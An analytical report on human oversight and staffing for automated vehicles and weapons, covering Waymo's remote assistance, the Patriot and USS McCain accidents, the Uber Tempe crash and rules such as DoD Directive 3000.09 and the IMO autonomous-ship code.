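All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January shows a limit to this safeguard. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB found that the agent replied "No" and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

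A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. It is harder for the car to reject an answer that its software requested because it was unsure. The same would be true of a patrol boat that relies on an officer to tell it whether a contact is a fishing boat. If she answers in haste, the boat has little to check her answer against. How well human approval protects against the machine's errors depends on how carefully the person looks, and Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness.

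Markey's staff asked whether the agent in the Austin case lacked a U.S. driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. The NTSB says the agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the mistake.

### Seven companies compared

The table combines the companies' replies with figures they later gave to Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, who published them in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Delays are one-way signal times in milliseconds.

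| Company | Location of agents | Qualifications | Delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | U.S. licence, five years of driving | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | U.S. licence, remote operations experience | 100–140; 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | U.S. licence, except for a few agents with disabilities | 300 to the agent, 80 back | No |
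| Nuro | United States | U.S. licence, clean record | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | U.S. licence held for three years | Not given | As a last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Local licence, clean record | 150 in the U.S., 250 abroad | No, but has an unused 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | Driving licence, record check | 333 at worst | No |

Of the seven companies, only Waymo said how many agents it has on duty. May Mobility called its team "relatively small" and the other five gave no number, so nobody can compute a staffing ratio for those six. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, which Markey's office calls an unprecedented safety risk. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex emergencies for American staff.

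Markey's office is also concerned about the differences in delay. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. A car at 25 miles an hour travels about nine feet in 250 milliseconds, which matters far more to someone steering remotely than to someone advising a stationary car. Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets its agents drive, so its missing delay figure matters most. Its agents can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, after other measures have failed.

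Waymo's tool is more limited. It lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move slowly off a fast road at fixed steering angles, and as of February Waymo had used it only in training.

Working hours also vary, as delays do. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and get a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Long shifts may be less harmful for people who answer questions than for people who watch quiet screens, since answering gives them something to do. The replies contain no error rates by hour of shift, so they don't show which arrangement is better.

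Most of these descriptions come from the companies themselves. Waymo's has some outside support because the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited its programme in 2025, spending several days at a centre and checking whether the work counted as assistance rather than driving.

### What the companies would not disclose

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people intervene. Aurora said only that the frequency "varies". Waymo tracks its requests by city and time of day but treats the numbers as trade secrets. It also listed its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential, although it gave both the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet in the same letter. Several companies withheld records of incidents involving remote assistance. Motional said it had had none.

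Staffing figures do not show how often the cars need help. With 70 agents on duty, Waymo's 400,000 rides a week come to about 34 rides per agent per hour. If each answer takes ten seconds, an agent could handle seven requests per ride and stay near the 70% limit on busy time that earlier research suggested. The same 70 agents could also be there mainly for emergencies, with one request in every hundred rides. A ratio of one agent to 43 cars is therefore consistent with a fleet that depends on people constantly or hardly at all.

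Motional disclosed a trend, but it has the same weakness. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% by 2026. These percentages don't show how the total changed. Suppose there were 100 interactions a day in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. The total would have fallen to about 11 by 2026 if the other ten had stayed constant, but it would still be 100 if they had risen to 94.

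Waymo argues that a raw count of requests would mislead because its cars resolve most of them without help. That is a fair objection to publishing the count alone, but Waymo could also publish how often an agent's answer changed what the car did. Markey asked the companies for this figure, and none provided it.

Even that would cover only the cars that request help. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Star, that a car in trouble often fails to detect the problem and so never requests help. In a hypothetical comparison, one fleet requests help ten times in 1,000 miles and misses one situation in which it should have, while another requests help twice and misses five. The second fleet looks more autonomous and needs fewer agents, but it deserves less trust. To judge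 whether people trust a fleet too much or too little, outsiders need to know both how often it requests help and how often it fails to do so when it should.

Markey (2026) wrote to the federal road safety agency on 31 March asking for an investigation. He accepted that remote operators are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that "a concentrated spike" in requests caused a backlog.

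It took longer to release the number of stalled cars, as the title of Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reflects. Three weeks later, in a filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this sequence:

- From noon, signals began to fail. The cars had no notable trouble for about five hours.
- At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume, and agents took longer than usual to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion.
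- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of almost two per car. Some press reports misreported this as about 1,600 stalled cars. Waymo says the total includes stops for ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and KQED reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Emergency workers moved two more.

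Waymo has not said how long the answers took. The filing shows only that exchanges which normally take seconds became slow enough to leave some cars stopped at junctions. The extra tenth of a second a signal takes to reach the Philippines is trivial compared with that delay.

The size of the fleet alone does not explain the backlog. If all 829 cars had sent one request at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could have cleared them in about six minutes. But the dark junctions in San Francisco kept producing new requests for hours, unlike the single burst in the invented queue of forty vehicles. A car that crossed one dark junction soon reached another and might ask again. Cars in other cities were presumably still sending requests too, and only agents with the right certificate could answer.

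Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately, because an agent who takes the next request from a pool may not know which car has to move first. One officer watching six boats in a channel could see the whole jam, but she would have nobody to share the requests with.

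Waymo had to answer calls from people while its cars were also requesting help. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo blamed the surge in requests for the hotline delays as well, according to a summary of a March city hearing by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the two overlap, because software that requests help less often needs fewer staff to respond.

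### What changed afterwards

Waymo added an internal alert for sudden rises in the cars' confirmation requests about dark traffic signals, so that managers can act sooner. Staff can also now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces how many requests they send. Waymo said it had introduced the requests out of caution early in its deployment and was adapting them to a larger fleet.

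With the second change, cars cross more dark junctions without a person's approval. Whether this is wise depends on how often agents used to answer "wait". If they almost never did, the checks added delay and little safety. If they did so once in 50 requests, cars may now make some crossings that an agent would have stopped. Waymo presumably knows the number, but it is among the information the company withheld from Markey.

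Waymo also told the city hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its incident manager, Sam Cooper, could not say how many people it had added. A navy would find this harder to copy, because Waymo can move work between centres, while a ship at sea has only the trained operators it brought.

The next large test came on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. Waymo had sent an employee to the city's emergency centre and restricted where passengers could call a car. Its cars still blocked junctions, and some drivers were stuck behind them for over three hours, The Star reports. Several cars ran out of battery, and tow trucks could not get through the traffic to reach them. Waymo said that a number of factors had caused the congestion and that unusual incidents were becoming less frequent as it expanded. The cars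 with flat batteries needed people and trucks that could reach them, so more agents at consoles would not have helped.

California let Waymo expand its service area in August. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, Huneycutt (2026) writes for the state regulator that Waymo described its response teams and its procedures for major disruptions, and that staff found the answer responsive. Staff reviewed documents to assess whether the safety plan met the state's requirements, but this review did not test how many simultaneous requests Waymo's agents can handle.

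### Operators and drones in Ukraine

The military staffing record from the war in Ukraine is much thinner. Drake's RUSI commentary gives the usual ratio as one operator per cheap reusable drone. That ratio describes observed practice, but it leaves out the people who arm, launch and repair the drones.

His case for giving each operator several drones is a proposal, not a record of practice. A maker's demonstration with several drones in the air would not provide that record unless the maker also recorded how many people stood by, how often they took over and how many missions succeeded under jamming.

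Waymo's ratio doesn't show what ratio a drone unit could achieve. A robotaxi steers itself and can wait for an answer, while a drone flown by hand has almost no neglect time, the time it can operate without the operator's attention. Navigation software could free some of the operator's time, but a drone that loses its link near the front can't stop and wait for help as a robotaxi can.

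## Accidents under reduced crews and automated control

In a war or a crowded strait, a crew that misunderstands its automation can cause deaths within minutes, whereas a robotaxi that waits too long for an answer usually only blocks a junction. Official investigators have reconstructed several such deadly accidents from recorders, wreckage and witness statements. In most of them, people were working right beside the machine and had more information than an officer supervising six boats from shore would have.

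### Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a U.S. Army air-defence system whose computers classify the objects its radar tracks so that the crew can fire missiles at threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a U.S. Navy F/A-18C on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to his aircraft carrier, according to The Register (2004).

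The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) presents the British inquiry's findings. A Patriot battery tracked the Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. A symbol on the battery crew's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

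The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, and a descending Tornado met them. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had trained mainly on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms.

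The Patriot crew had little contact with other people, although its size had not been reduced. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wide picture of the air traffic. They also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, and the Tornado's encrypted signal had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The airmen therefore thought they were identifying themselves, while the Patriot crew took the lack of a signal as a sign of an enemy.

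The inquiry found that the crew was fully trained and did not list inexperience among the eight contributory factors, although The Register quotes a description of "inexperienced US troops" who relied heavily on technology. More hours of the same training would have strengthened the habit of firing early.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. It found that the system's operation was "largely automatic", which would be necessary under a heavy missile attack. In 30 days, however, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software detected all nine missiles but mistook one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile (an invented rate). The crew would receive 41 false reports and nine real ones, so if they believed every report, they would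 be wrong about four times in five.

The Board also criticised Patriot's displays, but its full report is classified and the public summary does not explain what was wrong with them. In the British account, the screen showed the crew the system's conclusion, and nothing suggests that it also showed how loosely the track fitted the criteria.

The Board called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the Pentagon to fix the encrypted identification system, which had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and create safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British recommended a cockpit warning for every type of identification failure and a check with a controller after each take-off.

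Giving operators more control can also be dangerous, because a crew that stops to question whether a missile is real may die if it is. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Board judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Operators who can veto the software need information that helps them tell false alarms from real attacks. Without it, the veto will only make them fire later.

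Later writers have treated the shoot-downs mainly as a lesson about automation. *Patriot Wars*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS, presents them as experience the military can draw on as it adopts more autonomous systems. This use of the case is reasonable, but the official accounts give at least as much weight to failed identification equipment and poor communications.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain, 2017

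On 21 August 2017, the destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* while overtaking it in the Singapore Strait, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured.

The ship had a crew of 280, with 14 people on the bridge. Even so, the captain had made a staffing decision that mattered. Navy policy required a special team, the sea and anchor detail, for narrow or congested port approaches. The captain did not call it up because he wanted to give the crew more rest, although three of his officers had raised the matter with him. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* describes what followed:

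1. At 5:19 am, the captain saw that the helmsman was having trouble steering and controlling the speed at the same time. He ordered a second sailor, at the "lee helm" station, to take over the throttles.
2. While transferring the throttles, the sailors accidentally transferred the steering as well. They also unlinked the two throttles, so that each now controlled only one propeller.
3. The helmsman found that he could no longer move the rudder and reported a loss of steering. He had been holding slight right rudder against the current, and without it the ship began to turn left.
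4. The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The lee helmsman pulled back one throttle, which slowed only the left propeller and made the ship turn faster.
5. Three minutes later, a sailor at a backup station in the stern took over the steering. That station already had a setting of 33 degrees left, so the rudder swung hard left.
6. At about 5:24, the ships collided.

The steering had worked throughout, but the bridge team did not realise that control had moved to another station, that the throttles were no longer linked, or that the stern station had a left-rudder setting. They were trying to recover from a breakdown that had not happened, which is an example of too little trust in working machinery.

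The crew was steering in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard that could have prevented the accidental transfer of steering control, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). In its 27 findings, reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, the board concluded that pressing an emergency button on the console would have restored control of the steering and probably prevented the collision. It also found that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely.

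The ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations. The lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console, and investigators found that he was among the most tired people on the bridge. The captain had left out the special team to let sailors rest, but those on watch were still exhausted.

More people would not necessarily have helped. The tanker's bridge had fewer people than its company required, but the NTSB concluded that extra people would probably have made no difference. On the destroyer, trouble began when the captain gave part of the helmsman's job to someone else. A similar problem could arise if a second officer took over three of six patrol boats during an emergency, because both officers would always need to know who controlled which boat.

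The two official investigations emphasised different causes. In its 2017 report, quoted in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), the Navy mainly blamed complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures aboard the ship. It also noted that nobody on the bridge had been properly trained to operate the console during a steering failure. The NTSB put more of the responsibility on the Navy, whose weak oversight had left the crew with poor training and procedures. "Complacency" in the Navy's report covers much more than checking automation too little, so that finding is weak evidence that the crew trusted the console too much.

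The NTSB recommended that destroyers of this type use computer-assisted steering except in emergencies. It also asked the Navy to write clear procedures for transferring control, require sailors to show that they can do it, and adopt the rest standards that apply to merchant crews. The Navy has since introduced watch schedules that let sailors work and sleep at the same times each day. Professional Mariner reports that the Navy also planned to replace the touch screens with mechanical controls.

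### The Littoral Combat Ship and its growing crew

The *McCain*'s crew was tired, but the ship was conventionally staffed. The Littoral Combat Ship is a better test of deliberate crew reduction because the Navy designed it to operate with as few sailors as possible. Automation was supposed to do much of the work, and specialists would join the small core crew for particular missions. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) examined the first overseas deployment, when the USS *Freedom* was based in Singapore for ten months in 2013.

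According to Breaking Defense, GAO found that the sailors slept about six hours a day on average, against a Navy standard of eight. Sailors in some important departments, including engineering, averaged even less. The Navy had already added ten sailors to the core crew and sent contractors to help.

Suppose 50 sailors each worked during the two hours of sleep they were missing. Together they would do an extra 100 hours of work a day, about as much as eight more sailors working 12 hours each. This example is invented, and some of the lost sleep may have had other causes, but it shows how a crew can hide a staffing shortage by sleeping less while the budget still shows a saving.

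Vice Admiral Tom Copeman, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said that not all the automation meant to reduce work aboard *Freedom* had worked as expected. In Maritime Professional's *Fatigue Afflicts US Navy LCS Crews*, he also said the Navy had added 20 bunks. The Pacific Fleet concluded that the ten extra sailors had eased staffing problems, according to MarineLink. But GAO's *The Future of the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) still listed crew workload and training among the risks the Navy had not dealt with.

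The Navy counted on savings from automation before a crew had tested them on a long deployment. A navy can correct this mistake fairly easily by adding people if the ship has room for more bunks, but it has fewer options if the vessel was built without cabins. GAO could learn only so much from *Freedom* because it was one new ship with many mechanical problems. The crew's sleep records do not show how well a mature version of the same automation would work.

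### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

The clearest case of removing a crew member comes from the ride-hailing company Uber. One of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat because a new tablet had simplified the recording. Using one person per car also let Uber test more cars.

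The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians there, so it never classified her as one. Its classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and, later, "bicycle". After each switch, the software no longer used her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was crossing into the car's path.

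The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so it had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking. The car gave no warning during the pause. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from the woman.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash. But the operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

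Video and phone records show that she was not watching the road. The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", a pattern researchers had already found in the laboratory. Her behaviour alone does not prove that she trusted the software too much, because some drivers of ordinary cars also look at their phones. But she looked down for 26.5 seconds, which drivers do not do while steering a moving car, so she was relying on the software.

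A second person in the car might have prevented the crash. If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently, both would be looking away only 12% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because the second person's job had involved looking at a laptop, and two people in a car can distract each other. But few employees would stream a show with a colleague beside them. The NTSB described the second operator as both a way to detect hazards and a reminder of the first operator's duties. Bainbridge's night-shift managers had a similar effect.

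Uber could also have monitored its operators with the cameras inside the cars, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, so checking even a small sample regularly would have taken planning.

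Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars. Later tests suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited the speed to 25 mph. New cameras sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also kept the factory braking on, removed the one-second pause and changed the software to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Because Uber made these changes together, no one could tell from later results how much the second person contributed.

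### Robot boats off California, 2025

There is much less evidence about accidents with unmanned vessels. In August 2025, Reuters reported that a robot boat had stalled during a U.S. Navy test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another robot boat hit the stalled one, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. According to Dawn's version of the story, the captain of a support boat was thrown into the water during a separate test some weeks earlier, in an incident involving another BlackSea vessel.

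Reuters had video of the collision and spoke to a dozen unnamed people familiar with the programme. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the footage, in which a boat approaches at high speed, hits a wave and rides up over a drifting boat. The video confirms the collision but does not show why nobody stopped the moving boat.

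TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) summarises the causes that Reuters reported as software problems, communication failures and human error. These are press accounts, not official findings, and they are too general to show which kind of problem the case illustrates. There are several possible explanations, and each would require a different remedy. An operator may have seen the stalled boat on a display but lacked a working link to the moving one, the display may not have shown that the boat had stalled, or the operator may have assumed that the moving boat would avoid it.

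The collision shows a problem with Bainbridge's advice on automatic stopping, because a stopped boat becomes an obstacle for the rest of a fast-moving group. Reuters also reported that the Pentagon had paused a contract for autonomy software with L3Harris, a defence company. The pause suggests that officials were concerned about the software, but does not establish what caused either incident.

### Overtrust, hidden information or too few people

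| Case | Mistaken belief | What people could not see | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | A missile was attacking | The failed identification signal and the wider air traffic | Trained crew with poor links to headquarters |
| *McCain* | The steering had failed | Which station was steering and how the throttles were set | 14 on the bridge, some tired or poorly trained |
| *Freedom* | Automation would save enough work | Not the main problem | Too few, even after ten joined |
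| Tempe | The car needed little watching (inferred) | The changing classifications and the pause before braking | One operator instead of two |
| Robot boats | Not established | Not established | Nobody aboard |

Overtrust contributed most clearly to the Patriot and Tempe accidents, but nobody measured trust in either case. The Patriot crew may have had doubts and fired anyway because they had only a minute. They had been trained to trust the system as a matter of procedure, so firing shows what they had learned to do, not necessarily what they believed.

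Hidden information played a part in both accidents and was the main problem on the *McCain*. It also limits how much extra staff can help. A third person at the Patriot screen would have seen the same missile symbol, but a working data link might have shown that it was a friendly aircraft. On the *McCain*, one sailor who understood the console would have been more useful than several who did not.

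*Freedom* is the only clear case of a crew that was too small for its work. In Tempe, one attentive operator could have done the job that night, but Uber had no dependable way to keep her attentive after it removed her colleague. A navy that wants one officer to supervise six boats therefore has to establish that she has time for the work and that somebody or something will notice if she stops paying attention.

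### Why accidents do not give rates

Even when investigators know how many trips came before an accident, they can estimate the risk only roughly. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. If the risk was the same on every trip, one death in 50,000 trips is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in two million. The NTSB report gives no separate totals for trips with one and two operators, so nobody can use it to calculate how much the staffing change raised the risk.

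An accident record can also look better or worse depending on the denominator. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in every 20,000. But the Defense Science Board describes only 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five was a mistake. The rate per sortie would matter to a pilot deciding whether to fly that day, but a crew deciding whether to believe a missile symbol would need something closer to the rate per engagement.

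Records of rule-breaking have the same weakness. Uber caught 18 operators using phones but kept no record of checks that found nothing, so it is unclear how common the practice was. The *McCain*'s bridge system ran for years without a major incident, according to a press investigation carried by gCaptain, but sailors may have made and corrected many accidental transfers of control that nobody reported.

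Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The British inquiry could examine the Tornado's wreckage, its data recorder and statements from both countries, while the Patriot crew had one minute to decide based on a symbol and an unanswered query. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that poor results in exercises had not led the Pentagon to fix the identification system. But exercises reveal many faults, and before the war no accident had shown officials which one was most urgent.

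The objections of the *McCain*'s officers are stronger evidence because they came before the collision and concerned an existing rule. But judging fairly how much danger the captain accepted would require knowing how often captains skipped the special team in busy waters and reached port safely.

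## Rules on who must oversee unmanned fleets

After the *McCain* collision, investigators could point to a Navy policy that called for a special team in crowded waters, and to the captain who had not followed it. Rules for unmanned vehicles are newer and less settled. They can be compared by who is responsible for a vehicle, how many vehicles that person may supervise, what the vehicle must show, when it must stop or request human input, and what it must record.

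In a harder test case, the night watch officer supervises 20 boats alone. At 02:40 boat seven loses its radio link. In the same minute, boat four sends an alarm about a ferry crossing its path, and boat twelve sends one about water in its engine compartment. She needs three minutes to understand and settle each alarm, so one has to wait, and she can do nothing about boat seven.

### Weapons and "appropriate" human judgment

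The main American rule for armed boats is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

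The appropriate level of human judgment depends on the weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire faster than anyone could approve each shot, so the crew exercises judgment when switching the gun on and deciding what it may shoot at. A commander might reasonably require a person to approve every attack by an unmanned patrol boat operating among fishing vessels. This flexibility is useful, but two commanders can supervise similar boats very differently and both comply with the directive.

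The directive places duties on everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon, so both the officer and the commander who gave her 20 boats are responsible. It sets no limit on the number of weapons per person. Most of its safeguards apply before a mission. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before development starts and again before units receive them. The controls must show the weapon's status in a form that trained operators understand, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant staff must also be able to audit the technology, which is less strict than requiring a log of every decision.

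The directive requires a weapon to finish an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, or else to break off or get further instructions from the operator. Boat seven has no link, so it would have to break off if it couldn't meet those limits. But if the boat is an approved autonomous weapon and its target stays within the limits, the directive allows it to attack with nobody watching. The original 2012 text was stricter about semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles, barring them from choosing new targets after losing their link.

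The directive covers only the use of force. It doesn't help the officer with her two alarms, about a ferry and a flooded engine compartment, because those are matters of seamanship.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine for choosing targets but didn't make it public. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

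The official described present systems and the chapter describes future ones, so both accounts can be true. But the official's assurance goes further than the directive, which does not require a person in the loop, so the Pentagon could stop keeping one there without amending any rule.

A presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language version of the Bloomberg story. In late July, Tan was still arguing that the existing definitions needed an update, though not an overhaul. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

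### Meaningful human control

Many critics of autonomous weapons want a stricter standard, which they call meaningful human control. The idea grew out of a fear that such weapons could roam a wide area for long periods with no supervisor. Nobody has settled on a definition, but Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, take four common elements from earlier reviews:

- Operators have enough training, and get clear enough information, to make sound decisions about the weapon.
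- They can intervene, and have enough time to understand the situation before they do.
- Testing has shown that the weapon behaves predictably and reliably.
- People are accountable for the weapon from its design to its retirement.

Suppose the alarms from boats four and twelve were requests to attack, and each boat would act alone after one minute. The officer needs three minutes for either request, so she would fail the second element on both, and she could not intervene on boat seven at all. Meaningful human control is the standard here that most clearly rules out this staffing. A navy could comply by giving her fewer boats or making each boat wait for her answer.

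Hepworth and colleagues think the standard is unworkable in war. Direct control needs a dependable link, which an enemy will try to jam. It also slows decisions, and speed is one of the main reasons for using autonomous systems. They find it paradoxical to field such systems and then limit their autonomy to meet a control requirement.

Diplomats have also moved away from the phrase. The United Nations group of government experts on autonomous weapons now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording is closer to the American directive's and has the same drawback, since governments can disagree about what a context requires.

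### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing control with "meaningful human command". They base it on mission command, a philosophy with roots in the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of a mission, the result she wants and the risks she accepts, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. The machine would become one of these subordinates, so human oversight would apply to the commander's intent and limits rather than to each of the machine's actions.

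The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who used it in a more specific sense. She modelled her "advanced control directives" on the instructions patients write about their medical treatment in case they later can't speak for themselves. A commander would likewise define in advance what a machine may do in a range of situations.

For the night watch, such an order might read: "Watch the strait until 06:00. Keep half a mile from ferries. Use no weapons. If the link fails for ten minutes, return to the meeting point." Boat seven would have instructions for its lost link, and boat four could turn away from the ferry by itself. The officer would have three minutes to deal with the flooding. She would cope much better than under direct control, provided that boat four recognises the ferry. The order doesn't help if the boat's software classifies the ferry as debris.

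The proposal's own analysis reveals a weakness in it. Hepworth and colleagues select six principles of mission command and, drawing on earlier work by Bunker, mark how far each applies to machines. Risk acceptance applies, while shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply only in part. Mutual trust does not apply, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine cannot return it. Armies can safely leave so much to lieutenants partly because lieutenants can return a commander's trust, ask what the commander meant, refuse an unlawful order and stand trial for obeying one.

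The two concepts may also be closer than their names suggest. The proposal treats meaningful human control as direct oversight and intervention, but two of the four elements concern testing and accountability. A supporter of such control could accept limits set in advance as part of it. The remaining disagreement is whether someone must be able to intervene during a mission. The paper illustrates its case with an imagined military operation, so it does not show how well real commanders could write such orders or how well real machines could follow them.

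### The code for autonomous ships

Merchant shipping has the most detailed rules. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). The code is voluntary while governments try it out. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), the code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, though the IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones where practicable. It excludes warships and naval auxiliaries, though navies can still borrow from it.

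Under the rules published in full in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, whatever its software is doing, and must have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre, which is an office, ashore or elsewhere, where people run some or all of the ship's functions. If anyone is aboard, the master should be aboard too. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment, and each needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over.

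#### Staffing a centre with several ships

The code sets no fixed number of ships per person. Each ship needs a document stating the minimum staff for operating it safely, and the centre needs one for each ship it operates. A centre with several ships also needs a joint watchkeeping plan, and every government that issued one of its staffing documents must approve it. The staffing must be sufficient for equipment failures and emergencies as well as normal running. If a company adds a second ship to a centre whose operators have approval for one, the government may have to review the assumptions behind that approval.

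Unlike the weapons directive, this system requires somebody to work out in advance whether one person can handle two alarms at once. But the code doesn't specify how to do the calculation or how long an alarm may wait. One government could approve 20 ships per operator while another refused five. Shipowners can largely choose where to register their ships, so they might prefer the country that allows more ships per operator.

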